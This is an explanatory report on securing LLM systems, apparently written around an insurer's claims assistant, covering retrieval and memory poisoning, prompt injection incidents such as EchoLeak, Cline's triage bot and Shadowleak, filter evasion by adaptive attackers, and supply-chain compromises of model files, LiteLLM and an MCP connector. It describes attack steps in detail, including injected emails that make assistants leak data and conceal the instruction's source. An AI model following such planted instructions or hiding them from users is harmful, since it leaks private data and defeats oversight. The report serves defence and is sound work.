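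Shared drives are harder for outsiders to reach, but one stolen staff password may be enough. Old folders also often have editing rights that nobody has reviewed. An insider who can edit the official policy page could change it directly, but planting a separate page is harder to detect because a manager who checks the official page will find nothing wrong.

### Controls before indexing

Write permissions should come first because they remove the attack's starting point. The experiments above do not measure the benefit, because they all start after the attacker has got in. Read permissions do not give the same protection. Many RAG systems already check which documents a user may open, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes one such system, AC-RAG, as a protection for confidentiality. Such a check keeps the insurer's fraud scores from people who should not see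 them, but it lets through a false page that everyone may read.

Approval before indexing keeps a new or changed document out of the search until somebody accepts it. How much this helps depends on what the approver checks. In a small, preliminary study by Qian, reviewers thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's fluent planted passages would survive review, compared with 12% for an older attack that produces garbled text. An approver who only reads for plausibility will therefore let most well-written forgeries through. For a page that states an excess, a payment limit or a bank account, the approver should confirm the figure with the person responsible for it, using contact details that did not come from the document.

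This is practical for a policy library, where a few hundred pages change slowly, but not for every email and ticket, which is a reason to keep those out of the shared collection.

Source ranking gives more weight to documents from a trusted owner. The ranking must use records the system keeps, such as the folder, the editor and the approval date. ToxicRAG's invented authorities and InceptionRAG's verification tags both exploit systems that judge a document's reliability by its claims about itself. A relevance reranker can't replace source ranking, because a planted text is designed to be highly relevant. When Hu and colleagues added one, their attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 78%.

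The insurer could also skip the ranking for its most important facts. If the flood excess is stored in a database field, the software can fetch it directly, and planted pages won't change it.

### Filters on retrieved passages

Filters inspect retrieved passages before the model reads them, but some simple ones fail. When Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates, the attack succeeded just as often because GPT-4 had worded each false passage differently. Screening for unnatural text also failed because the planted passages were fluent.

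*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first uses a second embedding model to group the retrieved passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second discards passages whose opening words repeat the question. The third has an LLM answer the question without any documents, then drops passages that clearly contradict that answer. By default, the system runs this slow third check only when the other two disagree.

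This filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the check for repeated questions, which alone lowered the rate on Natural Questions to 4%. That check works because PoisonedRAG repeats the question in its poisoned documents, so an attacker can evade it by rewording the question. The filter then relies more on its third check, which adds 16 to 19 seconds per query.

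| Defence | Attack and test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two TRIS checks (Munir and colleagues) | PoisonedRAG with reworded questions, Natural Questions | 45% | 32% |
| All three TRIS checks (Munir and colleagues) | The same | 45% | 15% |
| Combined search and answer-stage defences (Qian) | SilentRetrieval, Natural Questions | 57.5% | 25.6%, or 21.3% at the strongest setting |
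| RAGDefender, a filter for poisoned passages (Zhang and colleagues) | InceptionRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 29% |
| AVFilter, which looks for unusual attention patterns (Zhang and colleagues) | InceptionRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 72% |

The third TRIS check relies on the model knowing the right answer, a weakness that matters more for companies than in benchmarks. When Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training data ended, the check abstained on all ten. It would presumably do the same for the insurer's private figures. The other two checks still removed all the planted texts in that test, but these were the ordinary kind that repeat the question. The filter also needs at least ten retrieved passages to work. With five, 85% to 93% of attacks succeeded.

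Another approach has the model answer from each passage separately and then takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues built one such defence, HODOR, to stop the model from combining the two halves of a false answer. It reduced InceptionRAG's success in every setting they tried, but it also reduced accuracy on legitimate questions that need facts from several documents, as many insurance questions do. A majority vote also cannot help if the attacker has planted most of the retrieved passages.

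Filters are worth having for collections the company cannot control, such as the open web. For a policy library, strictly limiting who can add or edit documents deals with the same attack more cheaply and does not require guessing what the next planted text will look like.

### Tracing and removing a planted document

A company can easily trace an assistant's wrong answer to the document that caused it if the system logged the passages behind each reply, with the version and editor of each document. Without that log, the company has to repeat the question and hope the search returns the same passages.

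Software can help narrow the search for poisoned documents. RAGForensics starts from a known wrong answer and asks an LLM which retrieved texts support it. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it detected 85% to 99% of poisoned cases in tests against PoisonedRAG. It did less well against attacks that split the answer, such as InceptionRAG. When Zhang and colleagues used RAGForensics as a filter, InceptionRAG still succeeded 48% of the time on the Natural Questions dataset. Needle-in-RAG aims to trace the answer more precisely, to a span of text within a document.

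Chen and colleagues' own tool, TRACE, looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved passages before the model replies. This often reveals the attacker's chosen answer. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught more than 80% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. False alarms rose to 39% in a test with 17 sets of passages where several honest documents agreed, as is normal in a well-kept policy library. Because TRACE relies on repetition across several passages, it would probably miss a single planted document like ToxicRAG's. It also needs access to the model's internals, which the insurer does not have for a rented model.

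The company has to delete the document from the search index as well as deleting the file, because the index holds its own copies of the chunks and their vectors, which can keep feeding the model. The insurer should then check for other planted texts by asking the question again in several wordings and reviewing everything else the same account added. The log also shows which earlier replies used the document, so the insurer can correct any letters that quoted the wrong excess.

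### Saved memory

Some agents save notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or what worked on an earlier task, and look them up later. If the software finds notes by similarity, a false note, like a planted document, must come up for the right request and change what the agent does. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists memory, documents and files as targets of the same attack, and notes that the planted content can persist across sessions.

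An agent's memory is easier to write to than a knowledge base, because the agent does the writing. Suppose a customer's email falsely says the insurer has agreed to waive the excess on all the customer's policies. The claims assistant summarises the email and saves a note that the excess is waived. Next month, another handler opens a new claim, and the assistant retrieves the note. The note doesn't show that the information came from the customer, so it looks like something the insurer had established. The customer needed no access to the knowledge base, and the email contained no instructions.

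How often this would work is uncertain. Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that searched documents in several steps, and succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on three document collections, less often than against a simple question-answering system. That agent searched documents, not its own notes, so the figures are only a rough guide.

The controls for documents also apply to memory, although none of these experiments measured them there. Each note should record which email, document or user it came from, so that the assistant can present it as a customer's claim. Searches about one customer should not return notes from another's file. A person should approve any note that could affect a payment, or the agent should check the policy system each time instead of saving the note. Notes can also expire, which limits how long a false one does harm. If the insurer deletes a planted document,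 it should also use the recorded sources to find and delete every note that the assistant derived from it.

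## Prompt injection and the limits of filtering

Prompt injection goes further than planting a false fact to mislead the insurer's assistant, because an injected instruction can make the assistant act. The model receives a stranger's email in the same run of text as the insurer's instructions. Developers label the parts of a prompt and train models to give the system prompt more weight than retrieved text. This makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction but cannot prevent it entirely, because the labels are only more tokens and a sentence in an email can look exactly like one the handler might have typed.

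David C gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score CVs against a job description. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model reads it.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into its database commands, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it.

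SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before filling the blank, so it can treat whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

A database engine handles commands and values differently, so programmers can enforce the separation between them. In December 2025 David C argued that LLMs have no equivalent distinction. Injection detectors, extra training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add one, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

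David C instead suggests treating an LLM as a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". The designer should therefore assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use all of its tools. If the company cannot accept the remaining risk after limiting those tools, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

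### From one email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built an attack on it called EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an email and wait for the victim to use Copilot normally. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the steps of the attack.

1. **Entry.** The attacker's email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through.
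2. **Retrieval.** When the employee later asked Copilot about a related matter, the search put the email into the prompt alongside confidential material.
3. **Hijack.** The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out sensitive details and wrote them into a web address on the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the instruction came from.
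4. **Link filter.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing them. The attack used a different format.
5. **Exit.** The address was for an image, so the employee's software tried to load it automatically. That software accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The service contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

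Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June, and customers did not have to do anything. EchoLeak showed that the attack route worked in a widely used product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anybody had used it against customers.

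Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips that link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, which closes one route. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. These options address the cause more directly, but Copilot then cannot use those messages in its answers, even when they matter.

### A bot with access to a shell

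An injection flaw at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, led to an incident in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the bot could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked, so a report's title could contain an instruction that the bot would carry out.

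Cline let the bot read the company's code but not change it. However, the bot's machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the bot could replace files in the cache, and the release system would then load them. That system held the passwords for publishing Cline's software.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1. Cline did not act until Khan published it on February 9, and then removed the bot within 30 minutes. While replacing its publishing credentials, the company deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

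The altered version installed a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Rizwan says that it delivered no malicious code and that nobody gained access to user data, but Khan writes in *Clinejection* that any attacker with a GitHub account could have sent malware to millions of developers. Rizwan says that giving the bot a shell was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". David C similarly advises assuming that the attacker can use the model's tools.

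### Filters against attackers who adapt

EchoLeak's email got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch prompt injection, and tests of defences suggest this was not bad luck. An early example of such tests is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, a centre at NIST that tests AI systems. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich. An agent gets an ordinary task, such as handling email, and comes across a malicious instruction in the data it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction.

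The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to these attacks, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used some of the tasks to write new attacks for that model, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's environment.

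In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of the defences were aimed at jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team tuned an attack to each defence's design, using automated search, reinforcement learning (training another model to write better attacks) or human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

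| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text in the prompt to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | Above 90% |
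| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. Reddy and Gujral's first recommendation after EchoLeak was to tag outside content, much as Spotlighting does. David C also says such markers make injection harder, which is probably true against an attacker who copies a known trick.

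The texts that got past the classifiers often looked harmless. One was a claim that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block a lot of genuine office email. Filters that look for known phrases, such as a demand to ignore previous instructions, are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the phrase.

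These were worst-case tests. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and their search against the classifiers used each classifier's score to adjust the text. Someone emailing the insurer would see no score, but could practise on a copy of one of the classifiers, since only Google's Model Armor is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They also found that people were better than software at beating defences. On a selected set of cases, the human attackers together succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

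### Results from 2026

Newer models resist injection much better, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

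Participants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the attempts included rough drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they did submit, 8,648 (about 13%) succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts.

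Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on another Gray Swan benchmark that used stronger attacks. Single attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If one vendor reports 0.5% and another 4.7%, the difference may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

Developers publish prompt-injection test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's card from July. On an indirect-injection benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. After 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best-scoring model from another company, and 20.0%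 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

Current models do worse in independent tests. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of agents, an AI judge found that 19.6% of attacks had compromised the agent, while a stricter mechanical check found 15.4%. No model refused more than 1% of the time. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in material that models use to write compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% against GPT-4o, a much older model. They succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, which a company might run on its own servers to keep data private.

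The Sonnet 5 average combines very different success rates for different kinds of attack. Attacks that tried to override its instructions never succeeded, and those that tried to extract data succeeded 2% of the time, so other kinds must have worked far more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they arrived through tools and outside content. The higher rates are more relevant to the insurer, because its attackers send emails rather than logging in.

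These numbers will soon be out of date. Gray Swan has repeated its competition with new scenarios through August 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest that pays people to attack agent products in their production form. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks, but a model that withstands other benchmarks may still be vulnerable to attacks they don't include.

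### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). At the 0.2% rate for Claude Opus 5, an attacker would need about 350 attempts for an even chance.

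Independence means that the result of one attempt does not change the odds of the next. Several developers and testers have measured repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked against their results. VentureBeat reported the figures for a computer-use agent, taken from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
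| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Computer-use agent without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

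The measured figures are all lower than the formula's, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because the average mixes easy and hard cases. Suppose attacks never work in half of all situations and work 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula predicts that 100 attempts will succeed in 63% of situations. They actually succeed in only 43%, because repetition doesn't help in the first half. Some of CAISI's five tasks likewise succeeded much more often than others.

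The formula can also err in the other direction, because a real attacker learns from failure and changes the text. An attacker emailing the insurer would get feedback, since the assistant's letters go back to the customer who sent the email. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

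A second filter has the same problem. If a filter misses 5% of malicious emails and the model obeys 2% of those, only 0.1% should get through, provided the two failures are unrelated. But an attacker can search for wording that beats both at once, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors this way. Safeguards lowered the computer-use agent's figure after 200 attempts from 78.6%, but only to 57.1%.

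The harm a successful prompt injection can do matters as much as how often injections succeed. The insurer could tolerate one strangely worded letter in a thousand, but perhaps not a single leak of its claims files.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The alternative is to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what it can do. David C recommends using ordinary software rules, since a computer applies them mechanically no matter how persuasive an email is.

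Least privilege is the most familiar of these controls, and a NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among those that organisations have begun to use for agents. The insurer's assistant already cannot release the payments it drafts, and the insurer could also limit its account to the claim in hand. The assistant could then do less, and a handler who wanted to compare a claim with similar ones from other customers would have to run that search separately. Companies can easily misjudge the limits, as Cline did. Its bot had narrow formal permissions, but it could run commands and shared a cache with a more powerful system. Cline now says that any such automation in future will be read-only, with no shell.

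Meta proposed a rule for deciding when limits are tight enough, which it calls the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. It lists three properties of an agent:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it. The insurer's assistant has all three, since it reads customers' emails, opens claims files and drafts payments. Copilot also had all three, though less obviously. It could not send email, but it could communicate with the outside world by loading an image.

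An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, one that reads strangers' emails and can edit claim records could delete those records without seeing anything confidential. The rule is a quick way to spot the worst combinations, but it doesn't guarantee that the others are safe.

Splitting the work between two models is often the best way to limit prompt injection. An insurer, for example, can have one model, which has no tools, read each claim email and fill in a form with fixed fields for the claim number, date of damage and invoice amount. A second model has the tools and sees only the form. If the fields accept only numbers and dates, instructions hidden in the email cannot reach the second model. The form can still contain a false amount, so the payment system has to check it. A claims handler has to deal with anything that does not fit the form, such as a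 customer's request that the insurer pay the builder directly.

CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this further. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before each tool call. For the water-damage claim, the program might fetch the invoice, extract the amount, look up the customer's bank details and draft a payment. An email could falsify the amount but not add a step, and a rule could require that bank details come only from the policy system.

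CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Someone has to write and maintain its rules, and it suits work whose steps are clear from the start. A request such as "deal with whatever this customer is asking for" does not fit, because the steps depend on the customer's email, which is untrusted.

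Limits on outbound data can stop a leak even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. The insurer can have the assistant display plain text, with no images or outside links, and send letters only to the address on the policy. Staff then lose clickable links to documents, and customers who have moved need their address updated manually before they can receive letters. A list of approved destinations offers less protection if any of them forwards requests, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.

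Some leaks bypass the company's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The agent ran on the vendor's servers, so the request might never appear in the company's own monitoring. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests. A company that uses a hosted agent with access to its mail has to ask the vendor which sites the agent can visit and whether the customer can restrict them.

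### Approval and logs

Human approval lets a company keep a useful but risky function, which is why Meta's rule allows it as the exception. But people get used to approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. A handler who releases 40 payments a day approves about 8,000 in a working year of 200 days. If one of them results from an injection, the handler has probably approved thousands of legitimate ones first and may by then be clicking without reading. Checking each payment properly for two minutes would take each handler about 270 hours a year, or roughly seven working weeks, which is much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

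The attacker can also hide the evidence. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply concealed it, and participants still succeeded thousands of times. Agents record their steps, but the records are too long and complex for most users to check.

Approval works better when it is rare and when the screen shows facts that the model did not write. The insurer could let payments below £500 go through if the bank account is already on file, and ask a handler to approve the rest. The approval screen should take the payee and account number from the payment system and flag either if it is new. An attacker who knows the threshold could stay just under it, so the insurer also needs a daily cap for each claim. Lower limits reduce fraud but delay more payments, and the insurer can adjust them as it sees how many payments handlers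 reject.

Logging can reveal an injection early, though it does not prevent one. David C advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, as well as its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of one. In EchoLeak, the answer hid the email that caused it, but a log of retrieved passages would still have listed that email. The logs hold the same customer data as the claims files, so the insurer has to protect them and decide how long to keep them. Somebody also has to read the alerts.

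After the February incident, Cline checked every release it had published since December against its records of who had built each one and from which code, and found no other unauthorised version. It could rule out a wider compromise because these records did not depend on anything the bot had written.

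## Compromised models, software packages, tools and vendors

In February 2026, people who updated Cline from its official source received a release containing changes Cline had not made. Companies get most parts of an LLM system from outside suppliers, and each part gives an attacker something different to alter.

| Link | What the company takes in | What an attacker can alter | Check that catches it |
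|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Weights from a public hub | Code inside the file, or the weights themselves | A file format that holds only data; for altered weights, a hash from the developer |
| Software packages | Libraries, and the further libraries those need | A new version, or a package with a misleading name | Fixed versions with hashes |
| Agent tools | Programs that connect an agent to email, databases and other services | A later version of the tool | The same as for packages, plus a look at what the tool sends out |
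| Vendors | Bought software that holds keys to the company's systems | Nothing at the company: the attacker steals the keys from the vendor | Narrow permissions and alerts on unusual use of the keys |
| Hosted models | Replies from a model on the vendor's servers | Usually nothing, but the vendor can change the model | A dated model version and a regular set of test questions |

### Model files that run code

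A model file stores billions of numbers and the way they fit together. Many files for PyTorch, a software library widely used to build models, store them with pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. Legitimate files use this to assemble tables of numbers, but an attacker can use it to start a program when the file is loaded, before the model produces any output. The program runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file.

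Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models, developed the safetensors format to remove the risk that loading a model file runs malicious code. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has no code to run, because the format cannot express instructions.

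In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code in their files. One gave a remote server control of any computer that loaded it. The server's address belonged to a research network, so the model may have been a researcher's test. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle instructions, but a year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way and broken the data after the malicious part. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the harmful code ran before the loading failed. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report.

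PyTorch has blocked arbitrary functions by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. A researcher later found a way around the same setting in older versions. A company is safest if it accepts only safetensors files and loads them with current software. Some models still come with Python files, which the loading library runs if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. A safetensors file can also contain a backdoored model, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

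The insurer rents its main model, so the vendor looks after the model's files. But the insurer's document search uses a small embedding model that the company may well have downloaded from a public hub.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to models from many vendors in one format. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that all their model traffic passes through, so it often holds the keys to every AI service they use. Programmers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

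The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws and that many companies run automatically. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that on March 19, attackers changed the version labels on Trivy's automation script to point to a malicious release. On March 24, LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version and got the malicious release, which stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on the PyPI registry. The attackers then uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

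Both versions searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 did so only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, added a file that Python runs every time it starts, including during installation, so the victim did not have to use LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how a bug in the malware exposed the attack. The malware's startup file launched another copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another, until the engineer's laptop ground to a halt with 11,000 processes running. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM. A code editor had started an old connector for AI tools, which automatically fetched the newest, poisoned version minutes after its upload. When the engineer asked Claude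 to investigate, it first attributed the strange commands to its own normal activity, and found the rogue package only after more questions. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures probably deserve more weight because it runs the registry. A company checking its own records should use the longest window, and LiteLLM told users to check any installation made during a period of more than five hours.

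Downloads can outnumber victims because automated build systems may install the same package many times a day. PyPI estimated from the usual download rate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the compromised versions. A company could therefore receive the malware through a package it had chosen for another purpose.

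In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the LiteLLM attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. CloudSEK stressed that the estimate did not prove attackers had got into them. Removing the package does not cancel a stolen key, and some of these organisations may still have been using the same keys five months later.

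### A second compromise in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. It adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces the permanent publishing token with one that expires quickly. It also began signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, and requiring release approval from an account locked to one device.

According to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the company's investigation. On May 27, somebody had put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system in a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the system and take a token that belonged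 to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and gave access to all its code. From there the attacker stole two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM had also relaxed its approval rule earlier that week, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The compromised version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Container images included it for about two and a half hours, under labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that about four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker began testing which stolen Amazon cloud keys could run AI models. Security firms call it LLMjacking when a criminal runs models at a victim's expense.

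### Package names that a model invented

LLMs that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If the same invented name keeps coming up, an attacker can register it on a public registry, upload malware under that name and wait for someone to install it, without having to break into a real package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples to measure how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names came back in all ten repeats, so an attacker could find the most common ones by asking the same questions. These models are now old,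 and current rates may be different.

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, tested whether people would install such a package by registering an invented name, "huggingface-cli", as an empty package. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Coding agents add to the risk because they can install a package without a programmer looking at the name.

### A connector that copied every email

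An agent needs connector software to use other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets any agent use any connector built to the standard. These connectors are called MCP servers, although they are often small programs on an employee's laptop. An MCP server supplies the list of tools that goes into the agent's prompt and carries out the actions the agent chooses, using credentials the company has given it.

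Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password resets, and it publishes an official MCP server. A developer copied that code and put it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi Security, which found the attack, says the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. A company that installed it would have seen its emails arrive as usual.

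Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week appeared widely, including in SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at 1,643, which suggests that the weekly figure reflects one busy week. Neither number measures how many companies sent real email through the package. Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server found in use. The method is worrying even at this small scale because the developer earned trust with 15 harmless versions and then abused it.

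The previous section suggested that the insurer send letters only to the address on the policy. If the assistant's software checks the address before it calls the connector, it will miss the extra recipient, which the connector adds afterwards. To detect this, the insurer would have to compare the mail service's own delivery records with the letters it meant to send.

Companies also tend not to put connectors through the checks they apply to other software. Idan Dardikman, a co-founder of Koi, says in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that connectors run with the assistant's full privileges, yet "don't appear in any asset inventory" and do not go through vendor review. Koi sells security products, but FutureSearch's experience supports his point, since malware got in through a connector that the company's staff had mostly stopped using.

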